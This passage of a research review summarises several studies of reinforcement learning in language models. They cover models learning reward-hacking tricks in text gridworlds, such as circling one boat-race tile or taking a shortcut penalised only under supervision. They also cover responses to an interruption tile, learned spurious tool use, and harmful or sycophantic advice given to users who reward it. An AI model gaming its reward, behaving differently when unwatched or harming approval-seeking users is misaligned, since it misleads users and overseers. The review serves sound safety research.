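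The citations may be more dangerous, because they make a useless response look authoritative. After training, the researchers extracted 12 case names on a smaller test set. All 12 had a plausible format, but the researchers did not check whether the cases exist.

The study covers one model, one random seed and one set of reward weights. The rise in accuracy among answered questions is based on about 35 answers. On the smaller test set, that accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the model answered only five questions after training.

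### Language models in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of older gridworld safety tests into text. In each of the four tests below, the proxy reward omits something the designers care about. The table gives average rewards for two models not trained on the tasks.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, proxy | GPT-5-mini, true | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, proxy | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, true |
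|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden shortcut, penalised only under supervision | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Watering tomatoes | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Boat race | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Accepting interruption | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In the boat race, the proxy rewards crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the true objective is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini often stepped back and forth over one tile, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's high true reward for accepting interruption was accidental, because the model mistook the tile that could shut it down for an item to collect.

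The prompts did not state the objective, so some failures may reflect confusion about the task. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its true reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. That was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking had received without that instruction.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the proxy rewards. In the boat race, all four learned to step back and forth. The two largest earned a proxy reward of about 22, close to the 24 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps, but their true reward was near 0, compared with 48 for completing laps. On the forbidden-shortcut task, the largest model earned a proxy reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25, although the researchers stopped its training before it had fully converged.

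These value gaps are large, but they are not clear cases of reward hacking as defined here. All four models scored near the bottom on every task before training, so the largest model's true reward on the forbidden-shortcut task rose considerably, though its proxy reward rose more.

The researchers tried to correct the behaviour by rewarding individual steps more precisely, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and encouraging more random choices, but none of these worked. The models found a rewarding trick so quickly that they rarely tried the intended behaviour, and training can only reinforce behaviour that a model tries.

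### A misleading cue for using tools

Deliberately changing the inputs after training can also reveal that a model has learned a false rule. *Spurious Tool Use* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually required a web search, and 500 maths questions, which usually required running code. Every factual question had an irrelevant label. The researchers then tested the model on maths questions with the same label.

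A larger change in behaviour does not always bring a larger loss of accuracy. Adding a label that looked like a reference to a web index raised the search rate on one set of maths problems from 0.9% to 40.1%, but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. An instruction to put the answer between tags raised the search rate only from 0% to 9.5%, but lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%. A model trained without that instruction scored 89.2% whether or not the instruction was present.

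The model learned such a habit of unnecessary tool use only for search, the tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths questions. Attaching labels that suggested code to maths questions in training caused little unnecessary use of code on factual ones. When the researchers attached those code labels to factual questions instead, unnecessary searches on maths questions rose by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the label's meaning mattered too. With only two tools and one run per condition, there is limited evidence that the habit depends on competence.

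The effect almost disappeared when the researchers deducted reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, and overall accuracy did not fall. This penalty required them to supervise the choice of tool as well as the final answer.

### Harmful advice to some users

The most direct evidence about safety comes from *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). The researchers trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users gave reasonable feedback, and the other half rewarded responses that could harm them or that echoed their political views. The researchers measured how much more frequent and severe each model's harmful responses were with the second group than with the first.

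| Task | Rank correlation between model size and harmful exploitation |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General advice on harmful habits | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models did less harm as therapists but more harm in the other two tasks. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice task step by step. Presenting the model as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and harm. The result came close to that of the therapy task only after they also stated which users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between the groups. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, but they are also better at detecting from a user's style who wants approval.

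The title attributes the effect to safety training, but the researchers tested this directly only in the therapy task. In that task, two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models did not. GRPO reinforces only the model's own responses, so safety training can help by making harmful responses too rare to reinforce.

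Testing a model before training did not reveal how harmful it would become. Three models from the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, initially treated both groups of users alike. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model was more harmful than models smaller than itself, while the other two did much less harm. Most standard safety benchmarks did not predict these results. A test of whether models adopt a user's stated opinion predicted them for general advice, but not for therapy.

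The users were simulated, and a language model judged how harmful the responses were. Its ranking of 150 responses agreed well with human ratings, but it rated the therapy and general advice responses as less harmful than people did. The scores are therefore more reliable for ranking the models by harm than for measuring how harmful their advice was.
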